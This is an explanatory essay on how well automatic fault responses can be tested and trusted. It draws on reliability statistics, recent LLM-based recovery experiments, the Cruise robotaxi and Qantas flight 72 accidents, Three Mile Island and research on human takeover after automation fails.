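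The p² term depends on the motors failing independently. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept this assumption for hardware that wears out, if the parts have separate power supplies and good shielding, but reject it for mistakes in software. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

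Littlewood and Strigini explain how two versions of a program can fail on the same input even if their programmers never meet. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on correlated failures where possible. Experiments can reveal a strong correlation, but Butler and Finelli show how easily a weak one goes undetected. Suppose that two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. If the engineers then assumed independence, they would predict one joint failure in 10 billion hours, a thousandth of the true rate.

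### What testing can show

Engineers measure coverage by causing faults on purpose and counting how often the response works. A demand is an occasion when the response is needed. If the response fails with probability q on each demand, it succeeds on n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

After n successes in a row, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure probability q that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest q they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn), so qn is about 3 and the upper bound on q is about 3/n.

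| Failure probability to be shown | Demands needed, all successful | Duration at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Testing a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands is therefore practical if the tests are quick, although a single failure during testing raises the number of demands needed to about 47,000.

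The calculation assumes that the test demands resemble the real ones. Engineers who freeze the distance sensor 30,000 times learn a good deal about frozen sensors but nothing about causes missing from their list, because nobody can inject a fault that nobody has thought of. A measured coverage of 99.99% therefore applies only to the foreseen faults, and no number of tests will complete the list.

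Butler and Finelli considered much stricter targets, such as a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After watching it run for t hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours of perfect operation. Strong prior evidence would shorten the wait, but they doubt that anyone has evidence that strong about new, complex software.

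Finding and fixing faults during the test does not help much at these levels, because testers find the frequent faults early and the rest become ever rarer. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose probability of failure fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and only another long test would give confidence that it had not.

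Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now allows very extensive testing. They think this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to the oracle, the means of judging whether each response was correct. If the simulated road is always dry, 3 billion simulated stops will not reveal what happens on ice. They also correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can prove. What engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

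Real use does include unforeseen causes of failure. In their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Such records show that complex products can be very reliable, but the evidence accumulates only after people have started to depend on the product.

Software updates also weaken the evidence from past operation. If 1,000 delivery vehicles each need their emergency response ten times a year, the fleet accumulates 30,000 demands in three years. But if the manufacturer updates the software every month and cannot show that the updates leave the response unaffected, each version accumulates only about 830 demands, which supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 280.

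### Formally verified monitors

Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies a precise description for every possible input, including the billions that no tester would try. A monitor small enough to verify this way seems to escape the limits of testing. This is part of the appeal of Simplex, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. However, Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

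Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs in 1993. The first is that a proof can contain mistakes, whether a person or a program produced it, though they expected better techniques to make such mistakes much rarer. The second, more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality. For example, a proof of the Simplex switching rule does not show that the measured distance is correct or that the brakes will grip.

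Proof can still greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that a program contains no faults. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a monitor is perfect, and have evidence from 300 successful tests that even an imperfect one would fail at most once in 100 demands. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With testing alone, they would have needed 30,000 demands to support that figure.

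The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. The objection therefore holds for most programming errors in a small monitor, but it doesn't address the sensors, the brakes or the assumptions about the road.

### Stopping as a universal response

An incomplete list of causes matters little for a slow delivery vehicle on a quiet street, because the vehicle can generally stop whatever the cause. This is why stopping is the usual default response.

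An automatic stop still depends on working brakes, enough grip and a tolerable place to stand. A vehicle that stops on a level crossing has carried out its response, but a train could hit it. Each unnecessary stop also carries some risk of a collision from behind.

For some systems, shutting down is itself a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite an American air traffic control computer that was allowed only about three seconds of downtime a year. Its designers could hardly have it shut down in response to every unknown fault.

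### Responses worked out at run time

If a learned model could work out a response when a failure occurred, designers would not have to foresee that failure. Researchers have begun to test this idea on robots, vehicles and software.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), from Stanford and NVIDIA, presents FORTRESS, a system for robots in situations unlike those they were prepared for. Large models that interpret images and language are usually too slow to consult in an emergency, so FORTRESS consults them occasionally during normal operation to identify refuges and anticipate what might go wrong. When a monitor detects trouble, a faster planner computes a path to one of those refuges that avoids areas the robot could enter but shouldn't, such as the space under an occupied ladder.

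The FORTRESS paper's claim that its approach eliminates the need for hard-coded fallbacks and human safety interventions seems too strong. FORTRESS does not need a separate script for each situation, but it starts its response only if the monitor triggers, and the model can fail to identify a danger just as a designer can.

In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a vision-language model chooses a type of recovery manoeuvre when the driving system has no acceptable plan. The software then searches for suitable settings, such as how far or how fast to move, and verifies each candidate path before the vehicle follows it. Where the experiment allows the model to revise its choice, the software can call it at most three times in total per recovery. If the search fails, the vehicle uses a hard-coded fallback and brakes conservatively. The vehicle approaching the lorry had only one second before it had to brake,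 so it could not have waited for three calls of half a second each.

The best-looking result comes from *AEROS* (2026), which tested recovery in a robot control system. The experimenters made an alignment step fail half the time and ran 100 trials of each strategy:

| Strategy | Successful trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No retry or recovery | 49% | 39.3–58.8% |
| One retry | 79% | 70.0–86.1% |
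| One retry, then reset and make a new plan | 100% | 96.4–100% |

Even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of one in 28. The score also covers only one known fault, and the designers had prepared the reset that made the new plan possible.

Retrying worked well in that experiment because each attempt could succeed even if the previous one had failed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of two should succeed 75% of the time, close to the 79% observed. Retrying does not help when the fault is permanent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) examined language models that act by calling other programs, and injected faults into those programs. The models consistently treated permanent faults as temporary and kept retrying with small changes. One produced the words "Could stop" and then continued. According to the paper, larger scale does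 not make models more tolerant of faults.

Matching the response to the kind of fault can do better. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) assigned a targeted recovery action to each class of fault in similar software. In runs where a fault occurred, a fixed workflow without recovery never completed its task, while the targeted actions succeeded every time when the fault was out-of-date information or contradictory evidence. According to the paper, this does not guarantee success on other faults of those types, because the experimenters generated the faults from controlled templates. The result also gives little support for improvising, because someone had defined the fault classes beforehand.

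*CAX-Agent* (2026) compares prepared and improvised repairs more directly, on crashed engineering simulations. One strategy applies four fixed rules to the error log. For example, if the software cannot divide an object into small elements for calculation, one rule doubles the size of the elements. Another strategy gives the error log to a language model, which rewrites the input. The surrounding program limits the number of times the model can attempt a repair.

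The case for improvised responses is strongest where no person can help in time. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study an underwater vehicle that cannot communicate reliably. Conventional software normally controls the vehicle and invokes a language model only when performance leaves the expected range. The model diagnoses the problem and writes a new mission plan, which other software validates before the vehicle carries it out.

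Halba and colleagues ran 480 simulated trials with four models, all of the same fault, a shift of mass inside the vehicle. They needed many trials because a language model can give different answers to the same problem. Even 480 successes out of 480 would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 160 on the failure probability, and only for that fault.

These experiments weaken the first step of the argument. A model can assemble responses that nobody wrote in advance, so designers need to foresee fewer situations. Designers still have to provide a monitor that detects trouble, a check that rejects bad plans and a default response for when no plan passes. The model's variability also makes its responses harder to test than a fixed response.

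### The value of an imperfect response

An imperfect response can still be well worth having. With 99% coverage, the vehicle with two steering motors lost its steering about 48 times less often than a vehicle with one. An automatic response should be judged against the realistic alternative, which is seldom perfect either. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons also make mistakes and cannot act in every situation.

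They also accept that society may choose a less demanding requirement for some systems, at least in the early years of use. They want people to make this choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

At 99% coverage, the company with 1,000 delivery vehicles and 10,000 demands a year would have about 100 failed responses annually. Without the automatic response, its staff would have to deal with all 10,000 emergencies as they happened, which is probably impossible. But if the company treated 99% coverage as perfect and had no operator on duty at night, about two vehicles a week would still be left in a dangerous state, some of them when nobody was there to help.

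## When the automatic response causes the harm

Automatic responses sometimes fail to activate, but they can also injure people while running as programmed. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman along the street while pulling over after a collision. Off Western Australia in 2008, an airliner's stall protection threw people out of their seats, although the aircraft was not stalling.

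Such a response can be defective in three ways:

- **Wrong diagnosis.** A delivery vehicle mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child and brakes hard in front of a lorry.
- **Right diagnosis, unsuitable action.** The vehicle correctly detects that its brakes are overheating and parks on dry grass, which catches fire.
- **Suitable action, wrong moment.** The vehicle correctly detects an error in its computer's memory and restarts the computer, but does so halfway across a junction.

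Each defect needs a different repair. A better camera would help with the plastic bag but not with the grass.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. After the accident it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's description of the software blacked out.

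At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street against the signal and paused in the lane beside the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled. In Exponent's reconstruction, time zero is the moment when the Cruise car touched her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
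| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control activates because her body is resisting the movement |
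| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

While dragging her, the car reached 12 kilometres an hour.

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to stop in time, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. Braking slightly later, but still earlier than the software did, might have made the impact less severe. The software had tracked both her and the Nissan and predicted that their paths might cross, but it did not account for the possibility that a collision could throw her into the autonomous car's lane.

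The car's second movement was automatic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined the car's response after an impact. Depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, the car would either stay still or pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition.

The woman was lying face down, mostly hidden from the laser sensors the subsystem relied on. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

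A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for another.

The accident was therefore mainly caused by the software misdiagnosing both the impact and the lane, but its programmed response was also partly to blame. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Exponent found that the software's trouble recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference to what it did next, because it was already treating her as a person. Its programmed response to this apparent side impact with a person was to drive on and find somewhere to stop, even though somebody hit by the side of a car can also fall under it.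 Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating. If the software had been programmed to stay still after hitting any person, the wrong diagnosis would have done no further harm.

Another automatic response ended the dragging. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car was programmed to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a sign of a failed sensor. That diagnosis was also wrong, but stopping immediately happened to be the right action.

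Cruise's remote assistants, who were in Arizona, could not have prevented the second movement, because the first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car sent them a three-second, low-resolution video with sound, covering the moments just after the collision. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one assistant recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. It is unclear exactly when they connected. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before the connection. But when California officials asked on 16 October whether remote staff were connected as the car moved, Cruise said that they were, but that they gave no input until after the final stop. Cruise also confirmed that the car had started the movement on its own.

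On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars running. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by then, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5% to 39%.

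That is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, such a collision would happen between once every two years and five times a year.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It updated the collision detection subsystem and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in either recall report whether the update located impacts more accurately or changed what the car did after them. If it only located impacts more accurately, a car could still drag somebody after getting the location wrong.

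### What Cruise told the regulators

IEC 62853 treats accounting for a failure as part of the response to it, and Cruise did this badly. At 3.45 a.m. the day after the accident, an engineer told colleagues that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths and, when asked, confirmed that he believed the pedestrian had been underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before the company first briefed officials that day.

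Cruise's staff planned to show the officials a 45-second video and wait for questions. They briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Their preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue". But the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the second movement at once and asked about it.

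Well into the afternoon, Cruise's communications staff were telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team knew it had moved again.

The written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA requires a description of what happens after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports. The ten-day report, which a paralegal filed without a lawyer's review, stated that there was nothing new. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but the DMV did not receive a copy until 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates the taxi service, got the video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging.

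NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's silence about it. The silence may have reduced safety, since cars with the same defect stayed on the road for more than three weeks. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

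Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide a video from the DMV when it sent the same video to NHTSA that day. This is a fair point, but the investigation had limits. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, and a forensic examination could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Some employees had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Cruise and GM were also both clients of the law firm, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

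### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its flight computers pushed the nose down. In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to a fault in one of the aircraft's three air data units.

Each unit supplied the computers with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers lower the nose before that happens. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but some spikes gave 50.6 degrees. The unit had probably labelled the aircraft's altitude as angle of attack.

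The designers had planned for false readings. The computers compared the three units' values and ignored a unit for the rest of the flight if its value differed too much from the middle one for more than a second. They normally used the average of the first two units. If either one's value briefly differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds before returning to current readings.

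This filter could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

1. The first spike arrives. The computers reject it and hold the old value of 2 degrees.
2. The spike ends within a second, so the computers do not exclude the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the hold ends. If another spike is present at that moment, the computers accept it.

The average of 2 and 50.6 degrees is about 26 degrees, far above the wing's stall angle. The filter had caught many other spikes on the same flight, but it did not catch this pattern.

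Two protective functions then together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. People who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his control stick, which at first seemed to do nothing, but then the nose came up and he climbed back to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less violently, and lost 400 feet. The control system then changed to a reduced mode without this stall protection. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

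At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and injuries were more common and more severe among people who were not wearing them.

This too looks like a wrong diagnosis. As in the later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software lowered the nose because of false angle-of-attack data. Lowering the nose would have been correct if the aircraft had been about to stall.

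But the wrong diagnosis began with bad timing in the filter. The computers had correctly identified the first spike as false, and holding the old value was a suitable action. They then ended the hold after a fixed time, whether or not the reading had returned to normal. Flight 72 therefore combines two of the defects, bad timing and wrong diagnosis, because ending the hold at the wrong moment gave the stall protection false data about the flight.

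Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved like this. It then redesigned the filtering so that the same pattern of spikes could no longer push the nose down, while keeping the stall protection. The redesign was especially important because it protected the aircraft against these spikes even though the Bureau did not establish what had triggered the fault in the air data unit.

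### Whether doing nothing would have been better

In both accidents, doing nothing would have been better when the harmful response began. The A330 was flying level and needed no correction. The Cruise car had already stopped, and staying there would have spared the woman the dragging, though not her injuries from the two impacts.

Designers, however, have to choose a rule before they know which case will arise. The Bureau knew of only one flight on which this weakness had pushed the nose down, in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and the closely related A340s. Without stall protection, the 119 people injured on flight 72 would have been unharmed, but every other flight would have been more likely to stall. If the protection prevented even one fatal crash in that time, it probably did more good than harm.

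Nobody can count the stalls that stall protection has prevented, but an accident eight months later gives some idea of what is at stake. An Air France A330 lost its stall protection after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, then stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The protection might not have saved them even if it had stayed on, since it might not have worked properly with false airspeeds.

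Accident reports give a biased sample of automatic responses because they cover a pull-over that drags somebody but not one that keeps a stopped car from being hit from behind. However, that argument could be used to defend any response, however bad, unless somebody measures the benefit. A taxi company could record every time a car pulls over after a collision and check whether other traffic would have hit it in its original position. In its recall reports, Cruise estimated how often the defect might cause harm but not how much harm pulling over prevented.

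The record of the Cruise accident does include one prevented harm. A wheel-speed check stopped the car after it had dragged the woman for 6 metres, when it could have gone on for 30. Investigators know this only because they were already studying the harm the car had caused.

For a driverless car, doing nothing is also hard to define. A car with no programmed response to collisions might have continued its journey. The realistic alternative to pulling over is to stop and stay in place, which is also an automatic response and has its own dangers.

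A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a designer might decide whether a car should pull over after a collision. Suppose that staying in its lane leads to another serious injury one time in 1,000, and that pulling over removes this risk but seriously injures anyone underneath the car. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000.

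Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because the probability is likely lower than that. If the car has hit a person and lost track of them, the probability is far higher, and the car should stay still until somebody has looked underneath.

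## What people can and cannot do after a failure

An automatic response can park a delivery vehicle safely at the roadside, but a person usually has to get it moving again or take it away. That person's options depend on the information, time and access they have, and they can make the failure worse if they misunderstand it.

### Forms of intervention

People can intervene in five main ways, listed here in order of increasing authority over the system:

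| Form | Information needed | Time needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the system's question | A view of whatever the question is about | Seconds, while the system waits | A data link |
| Giving a command | The system's condition and surroundings, and which commands it can still carry out | Seconds to minutes | A data link and permission to give commands |
| Taking over control | A continuous, up-to-date picture | Seconds to get ready, then full attention throughout | Working controls and, from a distance, a fast and reliable link |
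| Going to the site | Where the system is and whether it is safe to approach | Minutes to hours | A way to reach it, and often keys or tools |
| Repairing or withdrawing the system | The cause, or enough evidence of danger to act without knowing the cause | Minutes to order a withdrawal, up to months for a repair | Parts, software and authority over every copy in use |

Answering questions and giving commands from a distance are both forms of remote assistance, in which a person supplies information or advice and the vehicle still does the driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example from Santa Monica, California. A driverless Waymo taxi braked but hit a student, who walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where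 it stayed until the police came.

Taking over control from a distance is more demanding. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts broke remote driving into steps. The operator waits until a vehicle sends a notification, then assesses the situation and sends driving commands. The vehicle checks and carries out each command and can intervene. Once the vehicle is past the difficulty, the operator guides it back to a safe state, requests a return to automated driving, and keeps watching until they disconnect. The operator therefore starts with no knowledge of the situation and has to manage a second change of control at the end.

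The person who understands a failure may not have the authority to deal with it. Cruise's engineers could ask about grounding the fleet, but the decision was up to the company's executives.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which forced water into the system.

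The reactor needed that water, but within three minutes the operators switched off one emergency pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other. They did not know about the leak. A lamp on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electrical signal that held it open, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also had no instrument that measured the water around the fuel, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising even though the system as a whole was losing water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill up, because it needs a cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure.

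The leak continued for more than two hours. The operators had seen high temperatures in the pipe behind the valve, but they knew the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and blamed that. A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve, and closing a backup valve stopped the leak. About half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

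Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove the people after the accident, because they had wrongly overridden a correct automatic response. However, the automatic systems had not closed the valve either, and a person had to work out where the water was going.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation does not remove the problem of human error. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants and aircraft in which an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

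1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, including the abnormal situations that the designers could not work out.
2. Manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set it swinging back and forth.
3. Knowledge of how the system behaves also fades, and people acquire it mainly by acting on the system and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
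4. Somebody who has not been controlling the system lacks a detailed picture of its current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture before taking over.
5. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal operation does.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do well. Bainbridge attributes this problem to the job itself, so replacing a careless operator with a careful one would not solve it.

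Training can help with the second and third steps. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she also recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. The operators at Three Mile Island faced such a situation when they followed the rule about the pressuriser.

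Training helps much less with the fourth step. Even if a delivery company sends its operators on a simulator course every month, an operator who connects to a stranded vehicle will not know what happened to it in the previous minute.

Bainbridge also points out that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. This would be a problem for a company that automated its vehicles to save on staff. Operators may also dislike running a system automatically. She knew of one plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present.

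In 1983 many of the people watching automatic plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who delegate work to AI programs and may never learn to do it themselves. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people who have lost the skill to take over become more dependent on the automation.

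### Tests of the argument

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how large the loss would be. Researchers have since tested a related prediction, that a higher degree of automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that an earlier analysis of 18 studies supported the prediction. With more automation, people did better at routine tasks and had less work, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse with failures. They admit that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

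Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, and the study did not find the expected harm to how they handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning warn designers against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

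In their reply, Wickens and Onnasch were defending an earlier analysis they had worked on, but their criticisms are specific. A valve in the simulated plant failed, not the automation, which was a computer system that helped the crews follow procedures. In the awareness test, crews had to identify which measurements were important, not give their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open.

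The two results may be compatible. Software that helps a crew deal with a broken valve could well improve their understanding of the plant, but that doesn't mean people would cope well if the software they relied on failed. The operator of a driverless vehicle is in this second situation when the driving software fails.

Medicine provides a more direct test of whether skill fades. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors worked first without AI, then with software that points out possible polyps, then without it again. The share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was:

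| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' performance was about the same after they used the AI as before. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly either.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

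The Norwegian trial does not rule out a slightly smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds, which would be a fall from 28% to about 23%. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctor still handles the instrument and examines the bowel while the software is on. The operator of a driverless fleet, by contrast, may go weeks without doing anything comparable to driving.

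### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. Each time was measured from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

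Across experiments, the mean of drivers' average takeover times was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments asked drivers to do very different things. In one, drivers had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.24 seconds). In another, they saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 9.3 seconds).

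Drivers take longer when they have longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found the following averages for the most common time limits:

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers who took over slowly in an experiment may therefore have been able to do it faster. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing another visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so the studies may underestimate takeover times for drivers whose cars have not needed help for months.

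The average also hides slow drivers. Two studies of individual takeovers give an idea of the spread:

| What the researchers timed | Takeovers | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the request to the first active input (*Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*) | 304 | 3.98 s | 1.85 s | 1.10–16.30 s |
| Reacting to the request (*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*) | 540 | 3.12 s | 0.62 s | 1.95–5.55 s |
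| From pressing the takeover button to regaining control (the same study) | 540 | 3.89 s | 2.81 s | 0.05–21.20 s |

The slowest driver in the first study took four times as long as the average. At 30 metres a second, a normal motorway speed, the car would have covered about 490 metres in that time, compared with about 120 metres for the average driver. In the other study, reaction times were fairly similar, and most of the variation came after the driver had pressed the button, so timing only the button press would have missed it.

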